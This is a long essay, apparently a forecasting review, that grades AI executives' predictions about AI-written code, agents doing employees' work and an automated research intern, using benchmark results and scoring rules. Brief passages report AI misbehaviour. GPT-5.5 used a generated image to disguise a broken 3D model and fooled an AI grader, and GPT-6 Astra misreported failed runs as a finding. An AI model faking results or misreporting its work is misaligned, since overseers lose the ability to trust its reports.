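Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its figures for AI-written code, because it sells Claude Code. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* treats the figures as part of the company's pitch to investors that it is unusually productive.

According to the same filing, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, when people wrote nearly all of it. If Claude wrote exactly 90 percent of the 2026 code and engineers wrote the rest, they would be typing more than four times as much as in 2024, even though they now spend their time directing and reviewing. For them to type no more than before, Claude's share would have to be at least 1 − 1/45, or about 98 percent, unless automatic tools produce much of the remainder. This is only a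 rough check, since the filing may count volume and contributions differently, but it suggests that "more than 90 percent" could mean nearly all of the code.

### A verdict for each reading

The table applies the slip ratio to the 90 percent claim, with the six-month end of Amodei's range as the deadline.

| Reading | Verdict | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All software, worldwide | Missed the deadline; whether it has come true since cannot be settled | Above 1; at least 3.4 if still unmet on 4 December 2026 |
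| Merged lines at Anthropic | Met late | About 2.4 to 3.1 |
| All useful code at Anthropic | Cannot be settled | About 1.2 or less, on Amodei's word |
| Merged lines on some Anthropic teams | Met by October 2025, perhaps on time | At most about 1.2 |

Anthropic reported a share of more than 80 percent for May 2026 and more than 90 percent for September. The share of merged lines therefore probably passed 90 percent between the end of May and the end of September, 14.7 to 18.7 months after Amodei spoke. Dividing by six gives a ratio of 2.4 to 3.1. This assumes that "contributions" in the filing means roughly the same as merged lines, and that the company would have reported 90 percent in May if it could have. Excluding automatically generated code could put the date in May or earlier.

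Nobody has published a measurement of the share of all useful code that AI writes. Amodei's statement in October 2025 came seven months after the prediction, which would give a ratio of about 1.2, though the share might have crossed 90 percent before he mentioned it. Greenblatt allowed that the claim might be true if one counted very broadly, but he thought few people would understand Amodei's words that way, since engineers who talk about how much code somebody writes usually mean merged code.

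If Amodei's prediction applied only to some teams, it was too easy to satisfy, because a small team somewhere was probably already getting 90 percent of its code from a model on the day he spoke. A prediction about "the code" should apply to at least a whole company. The fairest test of the narrow claim is therefore the share of merged lines at Anthropic written by AI. By that measure, he was right that the share would rise, but he predicted a rise two to three times as fast as the actual one.

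The second claim is harder to score, because "essentially all" has no set threshold. The Anthropic spokesperson put the company's share at 70 to 90 percent six weeks before the deadline of 10 March 2026, and the measured share was more than 80 percent two months after it. Neither figure is essentially all, so Amodei missed the deadline even for his own company. If Claude's share was near 98 percent in September 2026, as the volume figures suggest, the claim came true after about 18 months instead of 12, a slip ratio of 1.5. That would be a better result than for the 90 percent claim, since the last few percentage points seem to have followed quickly. Because Amodei said "may", his Brier score is 0.25 whether or not the claim came true. Greenblatt complains that readers often drop that word and treat the claim as a firm forecast.

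### What the miss costs in bits

Greenblatt also estimated how much the prediction should count against Amodei. A range of three to six months suggests that Amodei saw an even chance of the event happening within about four and a half months. From this, Greenblatt inferred a chance of about 65 percent within six months.

Greenblatt gives no formula for that step, but his figure is reasonable because it lies between the results of two possible readings of Amodei's range. If Amodei meant that success had a 50 percent chance of falling within the range, and was equally likely to come before or after it, the chance of success by month six would be 75 percent. If the chance of success was instead the same in every month until it happened, a median of 4.5 months gives 1 − 2^(−6/4.5), or 60 percent.

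A forecast of 65 percent for success leaves 35 percent for failure. Suppose that a rival had given failure 75 percent. On the logarithmic score the rival's advantage is:

log₂(0.75 ÷ 0.35) ≈ 1.1 bits

The rival, who gave failure a 75 percent chance, placed about 2.1 times as much probability on what happened as Amodei did. Greenblatt had predicted that the claim would fail and guesses that he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei. He doesn't state his probability, so the 75 percent is only a value that fits his guess. Even a rival certain of failure would have gained only log₂(1 ÷ 0.35), or 1.5 bits. If the event had happened in time, the rival with 75 percent on failure would have lost 1.4 bits to Amodei.

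A difference of about 1 bit is small. Someone who guesses one coin toss correctly with complete confidence gains the same lead over someone who says 50 percent. The rival's lead grows if Amodei's "I think" expressed more confidence than Greenblatt assumed. It rises to 1.6 bits if the phrase meant 75 percent and to 3.9 bits if it meant 95 percent. Amodei's Brier score is 0.42 on Greenblatt's reading, 0.56 at 75 percent and 0.90 at 95 percent. None of these scores would show that he forecasts badly in general, and they differ only because of guesses about how confident he was.

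In the same article, Greenblatt forecast that the event, on a reasonable definition, would take "more like 9-15 months", apparently counted from March 2025. Fifteen months ended on 10 June 2026, and Anthropic's last figure before that date was "more than 80 percent". He too therefore predicted the event somewhat too early, unless the true share was well above the measured one. His error was much smaller than Amodei's, but he had seven more months of evidence.

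### Code outside Anthropic

For software in general, the early evidence is poor, but it suggests that AI's share of code fell short of Anthropic's prediction. In September 2025 The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade the prediction, and it gave an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40 percent of all code, but only 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence by itself. Rahul Sonwalkar, founder of the data-analysis startup Julius AI, told the publication that he wouldn't be surprised if AI wrote or first drafted 90 percent of frontend code, the part of a website or app that users see. He put the share much lower for backend code, which runs the infrastructure behind it.

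Company figures from the time agree with the low estimates. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said by March 2025 that AI produced more than 25 percent of the company's new code. A month later Satya Nadella of Microsoft gave a figure of about 30 percent, and Salesforce gave a similar one, as Nolan reports. She also cites a study published in *Science* in January 2026, which found that AI had written about 29 percent of the Python functions by US programmers on GitHub, with lower shares in other countries. The study covers only public Python code, and its data are older than its publication date. But unlike the company figures, it doesn't rely on claims by firms that sell AI.

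A simpler argument suggests that the prediction was wrong if it meant code worldwide. Anthropic had early access to its own models, enthusiastic staff and strong reasons to use Claude Code heavily, yet AI's share of its merged lines was still far below 90 percent a month after the deadline. The share at the world's banks, hospitals and game studios is very unlikely to have been higher.

The day after Amodei's interview, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that the share was "going to be more like 20-30%", as Fore reports. He argued that automated programming suits some simple uses but that an equally large number are too complicated for it. His range matched worldwide estimates for autumn 2025 well, but he gave no date, so the forecast cannot count as resolved. If he meant it as a lasting limit, the leading technology companies have long since passed it. Google's figure has risen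 to 75 percent, three times its level when Krishna spoke but still short of Amodei's 90. Mark Zuckerberg predicted in January 2025 that an AI agent would match a good mid-level engineer that year, but the share of code written by AI cannot settle that forecast because it concerns ability.

It is unclear whether the worldwide share has passed 90 percent since then. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, had planned to check the prediction after a year and expected to laugh at it. Instead, in *Claim Chowder* (2026), he guessed, without measurements, that AI might well be generating 90 percent or more of all the lines of code written on 13 March 2026. He reasoned that people had used AI to make apps, services and libraries that nobody would otherwise have written. Humans might be writing as many lines as a year earlier while AI added ten times as many, which would make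 the AI share 10 ÷ 11, or 91 percent.

GitHub traffic gives his guess some support. Anthropic reports that the site received about one billion commits, or saved sets of changes, in 2025, an average of 19 million a week. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week. If people were still making 19 million of those, the other 256 million would be 93 percent of the total. If AI agents made nearly all of those 256 million, AI's share of commits had passed 90 percent by mid-2026, about 16 months after Amodei's prediction, which gives a slip ratio of 2.6.

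That calculation has several weaknesses. An agent may commit every few minutes and a person twice a day, so AI's share of commits can be far higher than its share of lines. Ordinary automated scripts make commits too. Much of the new code may be experiments that nobody will run again, and AI's share of the code that companies depend on could be much lower. The calculation makes it plausible, but does not establish, that Amodei's broadest claim came true late, in a form he probably did not have in mind.

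### Why the figures disagree

Google reported an AI-written share of more than 25 percent for early 2025, while Anthropic later reported a share in the low single digits for the same period. Google's engineers are unlikely to have relied on AI many times as much as Anthropic's, so the companies were probably counting different things. A company's count depends on what its tools record. An autocomplete tool can record every suggestion a programmer accepts, but the repository doesn't show which code was copied from a chat window.

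Researchers outside a company see only the finished code and must infer from its features whether a model wrote it. If a programmer rewrites half of a model's function, researchers using one method may count the whole function as AI-written, while those using another may count none of it. The share also depends on whether they count code when it is generated or when it is in production. Claude's estimates for the industry are 40 percent of code generated and 20 to 25 percent of code in production. The second is lower because people discard or replace much of what models produce before anyone uses it.

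Averages also conceal how unevenly programmers use AI. In a hypothetical group of ten developers, nine write 100 lines a week by hand, and the tenth uses agents and merges 4,500 lines, 98 percent of them written by AI. AI has then written 4,410 of the group's 5,400 lines, or 82 percent. But if a survey asked each developer what share of their own code AI writes, the average answer would be just under 10 percent. Both figures are correct, but a count of lines gives most weight to whoever produces most, and agents have greatly widened the differences in output. Surveys of developers will therefore tend to show lower shares than counts of code in repositories for as long as adoption is uneven.

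The same thing happens inside one company. Suppose a firm has ten programs of equal length, and AI writes nine simple web tools entirely while people write the tenth program by hand. AI's share of the code is 90 percent, though the tenth program may be the only difficult or valuable one. Greenblatt adds that staff at an AI company may use the model more than is efficient, to learn what it can do and to test their own product, which raises the share without saving much work.

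The total amount of code isn't fixed, which may be the most important reason for caution about any single percentage. When code takes less effort to write, people ask for more of it, such as extra tests, tools for looking at data, and repairs that nobody had time for. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on them, so the fixes raised the AI share without replacing human work. An AI share of 90 percent would make Amodei's prediction true whether people write a tenth of the code they used to, or write as much as ever while AI adds nine times that amount.

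### Amodei's defence

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from February 2026, Patel raised the difference between lines of code and productivity with Amodei. He said that compilers, which translate programmers' code into processor instructions, already "write all the lines of software", but nobody measures their value that way. Amodei agreed. He said his prediction had come true "at least at some places", naming Anthropic and many users of its models, but called it "a very weak criterion". He also said people had misunderstood him to mean that the industry would need 90 percent fewer engineers.

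The first part of this defence is only partly right. Two weeks before the interview was released, Anthropic's spokesperson put the share at 70 to 90 percent. Three months later, AI was writing more than 80 percent of merged lines. "It happened at Anthropic" was therefore probably false for merged code when Amodei said it, and possibly true for all useful code. There is no count for the users of Anthropic's models. Some individual programmers and small firms had surely passed 90 percent, but Amodei picked them out after the fact, and some group of enthusiasts will always reach such a level before everyone else.

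He also misremembered the date, telling Patel that he had made the prediction "about eight or nine months ago" when he had made it eleven months earlier. If he had made it in May or June 2025, the six months would have ended in November or December, when Anthropic's share was considerably higher than in September. This was probably an innocent slip in conversation, but it made the forecast look more accurate than it was by making the deadline seem two or three months later.

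The transcript mostly supports his account of what he meant. Immediately after making the prediction in March 2025, he said that programmers would still have to specify what an app should do, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. He expected AI to make people more productive as long as such tasks remained. He never said that nine in ten engineers would become unnecessary within six months. But the misunderstanding was natural, because he brought up code in answer to a question about jobs, just after saying that he had "a fair amount of concern", and he expected AI eventually to take over the remaining tasks as well.

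Amodei's best-supported point is that the share of code written by AI is a weak criterion. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and Greenblatt guessed that even if AI did write 90 percent of the company's code, its engineers would be less than twice as productive. The share also stops being informative as it nears 100 percent. The value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at the prices it charges customers, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, according to Business Standard. Over the same months, the share of the company's code written by AI can have risen by at most 30 percentage points. But if the measure is so weak, it was a poor choice for a warning about employment, and Amodei began to stress its weakness only after people had disputed the result.

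Greenblatt was troubled less by the missed date than by how Amodei handled it. He wrote that predictions with dates are useful, and he worried that criticism like his would lead executives to stop making them. He wanted Anthropic to publish the number in an official document, with a definition, and its chief executive to say plainly when a forecast had failed. Anthropic published the number this way within eight months, but in the interview with Patel, Amodei still maintained that the prediction had come true.

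He also described to Patel the steps that might follow AI writing 90 percent of the lines of code. The second step is writing all of the lines. The third is doing 90 percent of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, including setting up systems, testing features and writing memos, and the fourth is doing all of those tasks. The last step is a 90 percent drop in demand for software engineers, which he also expects. Counting lines cannot show whether he is right about the third step or later ones, because those depend on whether an agent can finish a whole job.

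## Predictions that AI agents would do employees' work

Between January 2025 and January 2026, senior people at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic made four predictions with deadlines about agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The predictions are about jobs, so counting lines of code cannot show whether they came true. Three of the deadlines have passed, and the fourth is in January 2027.

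### What the four leaders said

In a blog post of 6 January 2025, Altman wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year, and that they might materially change what companies produce. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) quotes the sentence accurately but changes "may" to "will" in its opening line. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, soon made a more modest prediction. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recounts that Weil expected ChatGPT to start "doing things in the real world for you" that year, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Weil's prediction could come true even if Altman's failed, because an agent can do these tasks for someone without joining the workforce.

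Zuckerberg said on Joe Rogan's podcast the same month that "probably in 2025" Meta and the other companies working on the problem would have "an AI that can effectively be a sort of midlevel engineer", according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Building AI That Can Write Code Like a Mid-Level Engineer* (2025). Fortune (2025), covering Meta's results at the end of January, described an assistant that could review employees' code or write fixes for Meta's apps, which is only part of an engineer's job.

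The third claim came from Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, in April 2025. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns fully AI employees are a year away* (2025), the company expected AI "virtual employees" to begin operating on corporate networks within the next year. Agents at the time usually handled one specific task, such as responding to a report of a phishing email. A virtual employee would have its own memories, company role, accounts and passwords, and far more autonomy. Clinton asked who would be responsible if an agent that had been running for a couple of weeks hacked its employer's system for merging and testing new code while carrying out a task.

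The one-year deadline is in the reporter's words, not in a quotation from Clinton. Nolan (2025), in *AI employees with ‘memories’ and company passwords are a year away*, wrote less firmly that such employees "could be just one year away". It is therefore unclear how confident Clinton was.

Amodei made the fourth claim at the annual meeting in Davos in January 2026. According to a World Economic Forum transcript, he said that "we might be six to 12 months away" from a model "doing most, maybe all of what SWEs [software engineers] do end to end". He began the sentence with "I think, I don't know". He had just described Anthropic engineers who let the model write the code while they edit it and "do the things around it". His prediction included that surrounding work.

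### Releases came first

An agent can change a company's output only if a developer releases it, employers give it work that a person would otherwise do, and that work affects what the company produces. Of the four predictions, Altman's covers all three steps, while Zuckerberg's requires only that the system exist. Clinton and Amodei predicted that agents would be used, but neither put a number on the effect.

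The companies released their agents on time. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’* (Munis, 2026) describes it as able to carry out tasks with minimal human intervention. OpenAI released an agent within ChatGPT later that year. These releases are weak evidence of foresight because the companies control them.

Use of agents also began in 2025, at least among programmers such as Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who had stopped editing code by hand by November. Most programmers probably started using agents later than he did, since weekly commits on GitHub had reached about 14 times the 2025 average by mid-2026. That average would have been far higher if agents had already been doing much of the world's programming for most of 2025.

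### Agents on paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index gives the best evidence of what the agents of 2025 could do outside programming. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, built this test with Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork supplied projects from their own professional work. The developers started with 550 projects and kept the 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. The median project time was 11.5 hours, and the median cost was $200.

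An agent receives the client's brief and input files and must produce the finished work. Three trained evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| Agent or model | Year of release | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
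| ChatGPT agent | 2025 | 1.25% | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 1.67% | 4 |
| Manus 1.5 | 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages. With only 240 projects, the gap between three passes and nine could be partly luck, but luck cannot explain why all the 2025 scores are so low. Standard sampling error puts the true rate for Claude Opus 4.5, the highest-scoring model of that year, between about 2 and 7 percent.

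Poor quality was the most common fault, found in 45.6 percent of the failed projects, and 35.7 percent were incomplete, for example because a video stopped early or files were missing. Some had corrupt files, and others were inconsistent, such as a set of drawings in which the design of a house changed from one view to the next. A project could fail in more than one way. The agents did best at separating vocals from music, making sound effects and logos, writing reports and retrieving data.

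The index is limited evidence about Altman's claim. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out work that involves talking to clients, physical labour or results that take months to judge. Many of the projects involve 3D models, architecture, animation or audio, so a low score is weak evidence about software, where agents were strongest. The index also counts only complete replacement, so a project is scored as a failure even if the agent produced a draft that a designer could fix in an hour, which may have saved her a day.

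The test conditions also changed between 2025 and 2026. At launch, the testers let each agent spend $30 on a project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models could spend $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional applications. A separate critic agent checked their work against the brief and sent it back for revision until it approved the work or the money ran out. Part of the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent therefore comes from the better set-up. The agents of 2025 would probably have scored higher under the new conditions, but even Opus 4.5 would have had to pass 13 times as many projects to complete half of them.

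The best score then rose sixfold in less than eight months, but the best agent in these results still failed five projects in six. The Decoder reported 16.1 percent for Fable 5, slightly above the figure the center now gives. The center published three of Fable 5's attempts as examples, a ring design, an advertisement and a floor plan, and judged that a client would not accept any of them as finished work.

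METR's results on how long a task models can complete do not apply to this kind of work either. METR's measure assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for models, but in the Remote Labor Index, the success rate did not fall as projects got longer. Current models cannot transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. A forecast that agents will soon do a day's work, and then a week's, may be right for programming but wrong for other office work.

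### Partial credit and finished work

Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks that employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the results against the standards Epoch applies to people. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would hand over a task only if a model met all the requirements, so it would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

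A score of 65 percent is further from success than it sounds. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. The chance that it meets all of them is:

probability of acceptable work = p²⁰

If a model meets each requirement 65 percent of the time, fewer than one attempt in 5,000 would be acceptable. At 95 percent, 36 percent of attempts would be acceptable, and at 99 percent, 82 percent would be. Real requirements are not independent, because a model that misunderstands the assignment fails several at once, but the pattern is realistic. A model can improve for years without being able to finish a job, and then become useful for it quite suddenly.

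Epoch now partly automates one task, basic chart-making, and dropped it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt. On harder tasks, AI models still made mistakes that take an expert to notice. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then wrongly reported those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

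A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including two newer ones, and again none met the standard for employees. The tasks come from one small research organisation and include less software engineering than the leaders had in mind. But the models are a year newer than the ones Altman's prediction was about, and it is very unlikely that a model from 2025 could have done work that the best models of late 2026 cannot.

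The difference between partial credit and finished work may also help explain why the leaders expected agents so early. Companies often report how close their models come to a professional standard. For example, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, it said the model had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that this was the test's partial-credit measure. On a separate test of financial analysis, OpenAI reported that the model answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. It missed each of the other 37.5 percent at least once, so an employer who needs the right answer every time could not rely on it for those questions.

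Automatic grading can add to the optimism about AI agents. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on earlier models. The judge then put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9 percent, nearly three times the 6.25 percent that human evaluators gave it, and Opus 4.8's at 18.8 percent, compared with 8.33 percent from the humans. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D. Its 3D model was malformed, but it used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the room. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it, which current agents do poorly. The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it can measure progress even though it exaggerates how good they are. Nobody has shown that such graders misled Altman or Zuckerberg, and in January 2025 both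 were talking about systems that did not yet exist.

### Why twice the code may bring little more software

Tests of ability do not measure how many employers used agents or what they gained. Surveys of firms measure this more directly, but the results depend on what counts as use. A manager who says her company uses agents may mean a trial with five people or a system that processes every invoice. If 40 of 100 equally large firms answer yes, and 5 percent of the staff in each of those 40 work with agents, the survey would report 40 percent adoption when only 2 percent of employees across the 100 firms work with agents.

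Questions about profit are even harder to answer, because the manager has to guess what the company would have earned without AI. A survey from the middle of 2026 cannot show how many firms used agents in December 2025 unless firms also answered the same question in a December round of that survey.

Field studies of programmers avoid the guesswork by counting what people produce, but the result depends on which product the researchers count. Lines of code and commits come early in the process, while finished releases and people who use them come later. If coding takes only part of the time needed to finish a program, a large gain in coding gives a small gain overall. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law:

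overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Here f is the share of the time that went into coding, and s is how many times faster coding has become. If coding took 30 percent of the time and agents doubled its speed, the team would finish its work 1.18 times as fast. Even if agents made coding instantaneous, the team would finish only 1.43 times as fast, because deciding what to build, reviewing changes, fixing design mistakes and talking to customers would take as long as before.

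The amount of new code in each version can also change. For example, a team that used to publish ten versions of its program a year, each with 2,000 new lines, might publish 12 with agents, each with 3,400. Its yearly output of code would slightly more than double, from 20,000 lines to 40,800, while the number of versions would rise by 20 percent. The extra lines may be useful, for instance if they test the program more thoroughly, but customers may not notice them. More versions also may not bring more users, because people have a limited need for new software.

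Anthropic's own figures show a 45-fold rise in code per engineer since 2024, but nobody suggests that the company has shipped 45 times as many products as a result. Some of the additional work is checking code. Cherny said in February 2026 that programmers could not yet be "totally hands-off" and still had to make sure code was correct and safe. If an agent produces code faster than its users can check it, the unchecked code either waits or is released with possible mistakes.

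Critics argue that agents did not even speed up coding in 2025. *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised That Fully Autonomous Employees Would Be* (Wilkins, 2026) cites studies in which AI tools slowed software engineers down by producing poor code. These results fit a year when the tools were new and people were still learning when to trust them. They are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026, but they do count against Altman's claim, which was about 2025.

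### Whether the statistics lag behind the agents

People who expect agents to transform work soon argue that economic figures should be weak just before a large change. Hong and colleagues say that work which meets 65 percent of the requirements has little economic effect because a person must still find and fix every mistake. On this view, employers will hand over more tasks as models pass the threshold on them, and the economic effect will grow quickly. The sixfold rise on the Remote Labor Index supports this view.

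Another version of the reply is that the statistics leave out some gains. If an accountant finishes a report in two hours instead of five and spends the other three on work that nobody measures, her company's recorded output stays the same. Gains may also appear first in quality, or in small internal jobs that a company would never have paid anyone to do.

Altman may have been right if agents changed what companies produced in 2025 but this does not yet show in the figures. He was early if employers adopted agents slowly, or if the agents were not good enough until later. The second explanation fits the evidence better. Tests such as the Remote Labor Index measure ability directly rather than through company accounts, and the agents tested in 2025 failed at least 96 percent of the projects. Rapid progress in 2026 makes it more likely that Altman's prediction will come true, but late.

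### Verdicts by stage

| Claim | Deadline | Release | Use | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: agents join the workforce | 31 December 2025 | Met on time | Met on time for a few programmers; not met for whole jobs | Not met for companies in general; cannot be settled for software companies |
| Zuckerberg: a mid-level engineer | 31 December 2025 | Cannot be settled for writing code; not met for the whole job | Not claimed | Not claimed |
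| Clinton: AI employees on company networks | 22 April 2026 | Cannot be settled | Cannot be settled for a first case; not met for wide use | Not claimed |
| Amodei: most or all of a software engineer's work | January 2027 | Open | Open | Not claimed |

The word "first" makes part of Altman's claim easy to satisfy. Some programmers at Anthropic were giving agents most of their coding by November 2025, and if that counts as joining the workforce, he was right about that part. The rest of the claim is harder to satisfy, because a few enthusiasts at an AI company do not materially change the output of companies. No direct measure of output settles that part, so the verdict of "not met" depends on the low test scores and the timing of the surge in GitHub traffic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also lists the claim as missed, and the title of Newport's article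 presupposes that it failed. If agents have still not had such an effect by 4 December 2026, the slip ratio is at least 1.9. Altman said "may", so his Brier score is 0.25 whether or not the claim is judged to have been met.

Whether Zuckerberg's prediction came true depends on what a mid-level engineer's job includes. By November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 could fix about four in five of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, and many mid-level engineers would have struggled to match that on unfamiliar code. But engineers also diagnose problems, agree on designs with colleagues and maintain their code for years. Three weeks after Zuckerberg's deadline, Amodei still said AI was six to twelve months from doing most of that work. He had a strong commercial incentive to say that his own models could already do it, so his estimate is good evidence that no company had such a system in 2025. Zuckerberg's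 prediction also named Meta itself, and outsiders cannot check what Meta's internal systems could do. If the job includes all of this work, the prediction's slip ratio is at least 1.9, and its Brier score, based on his word "probably", is 0.56.

The verdict on Clinton's prediction is the least certain, because he said only that virtual employees would "begin" to appear. One company giving one agent a role and a password would be enough, and companies rarely announce such things. An agent that used its account with the independence of an employee would have been new, but software already had accounts. Two months before Clinton spoke, Okta, which sells systems for managing logins, had released a product to oversee such "non-human" identities.

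The closest public example before the deadline was OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that attracted wide attention in early 2026. Users could give it access to their email and calendars. Benjamin Larsen, who leads work on AI safety at the World Economic Forum, described it on the Forum's podcast as useful but still brittle, and warned that it gave hackers more ways in. OpenClaw acted for its owner with its owner's access, so it lacked the separate identity that Clinton had described.

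Wilkins calls Clinton's forecast "dead wrong" because agents were unreliable and caused security failures. That evidence shows that agents made poor employees, but it doesn't rule out that some company had tried one. The failures also support Clinton's warning that companies should prepare for agents that misbehave. If the forecast is read as being about wide use, and AI employees are still not widely used, the slip ratio is at least 1.6. The forecast has no Brier score because the published wording of the deadline is not Clinton's own.

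### The claims still open

The six-month end of Amodei's range passed in July 2026, and the twelve-month end comes in January 2027. He predicted that the model would be "doing" the work, so a model that could do it but that engineers used only for coding would not fulfill the prediction. He did not say whose engineers he meant, so, as with his claim about code, the result may differ between Anthropic and the rest of the world.

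"Most" should be defined before the deadline. One reasonable definition is more than half of the work that engineers at Anthropic complete in an ordinary week, with each task weighted by the time it would take a person. The model would have to do that work by itself, with people only setting the goal and approving the result. For example, if an engineer's 40-hour week consists of 15 hours of coding, 10 of testing and repairs, 5 of reviewing colleagues' code and 10 of planning and meetings, a model that does only the coding covers 38 percent of the week and fails the test. One that also does the testing and repairs covers 63 percent and passes, though that is well short of "all".

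Planning is likely to be the last part of employees' work to be automated. At the same event in Davos, Hassabis said that coding and mathematics are easier to automate partly because their output can be verified, and that coming up with the right question is much harder. Epoch's results fit this, since the models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. Even admirers of the newest models distinguish skill at tasks from the ability to do a job. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from November 2026, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but by a definition that leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. Asked to launch a business, the model did a great deal of work without supervision. It considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sales representatives and read the public agendas of 201 local governments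 to write the first issues, though the business would also need customers.

In February 2026, Cherny made a related prediction that "the title software engineer is going to start to go away" by the end of the year. He said "builder" would replace it. Cherny runs a product, not a company, so his forecast is included only for comparison. The headline on Munis's report said software engineers "could go extinct this year", a much stronger claim than Cherny's. Anthropic could fulfil his prediction by renaming its own staff, since a title can start to go away as soon as one employer drops it. Munis also reports that Cherny expected many other companies and programmers to have Claude write all of their code by the end of 2026. That would be a better test of his foresight, because it depends on what other employers choose to do.

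## Predictions about scientific research, drugs and biological risk

AI company leaders have predicted when AI would reach research milestones, although a model that writes most of a company's code may still be unable to choose an experiment worth running. How much anyone can trust the results depends on who can check them. Only OpenAI can measure how its own researchers use agents, but anyone with a suitable computer can verify a formal proof, and companies normally enter drug trials in public registers. Nobody can safely test whether AI helps people make biological weapons, so the evidence comes from harmless substitutes.

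### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI was aiming for an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. This goal barely qualifies as a prediction. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes him as saying "we think it is plausible", which is weaker than "likely". A probability of 50 percent therefore seems fairest, and it gives him a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the outcome.

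On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wrote the definition, took the measurements and announced the result, which makes this kind of success the hardest for outsiders to confirm.

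The definition is also less demanding than OpenAI had suggested a year earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reported that the intern was meant to speed up human research significantly. As with coding, doing single tasks faster does not necessarily make the whole laboratory much faster.

OpenAI's figures show that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (of eight hours each) for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. The figures also show that the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. If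 a researcher leaves five agents running for five hours, that counts as 25 agent-hours, or 3.1 workdays, even if four of the agents produce nothing useful.

Success rates are more informative. OpenAI had an AI system classify the outcomes of researchers' tasks, excluding those it could not determine, and found that agents generally succeeded more often in July than in January. But in the last six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at a hypothetical 70 percent of such tasks, they finished fewer than 35 percent without help. The definition also covers longer tasks, of up to a few days, and OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks grow more complex.

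Needing help doesn't contradict the claim, since human interns need it too. By OpenAI's account, the prediction came true on time, with a slip ratio of about 0.9. It isn't possible to tell whether the intern has made research much faster. Researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output.

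### Agents given two unpublished studies

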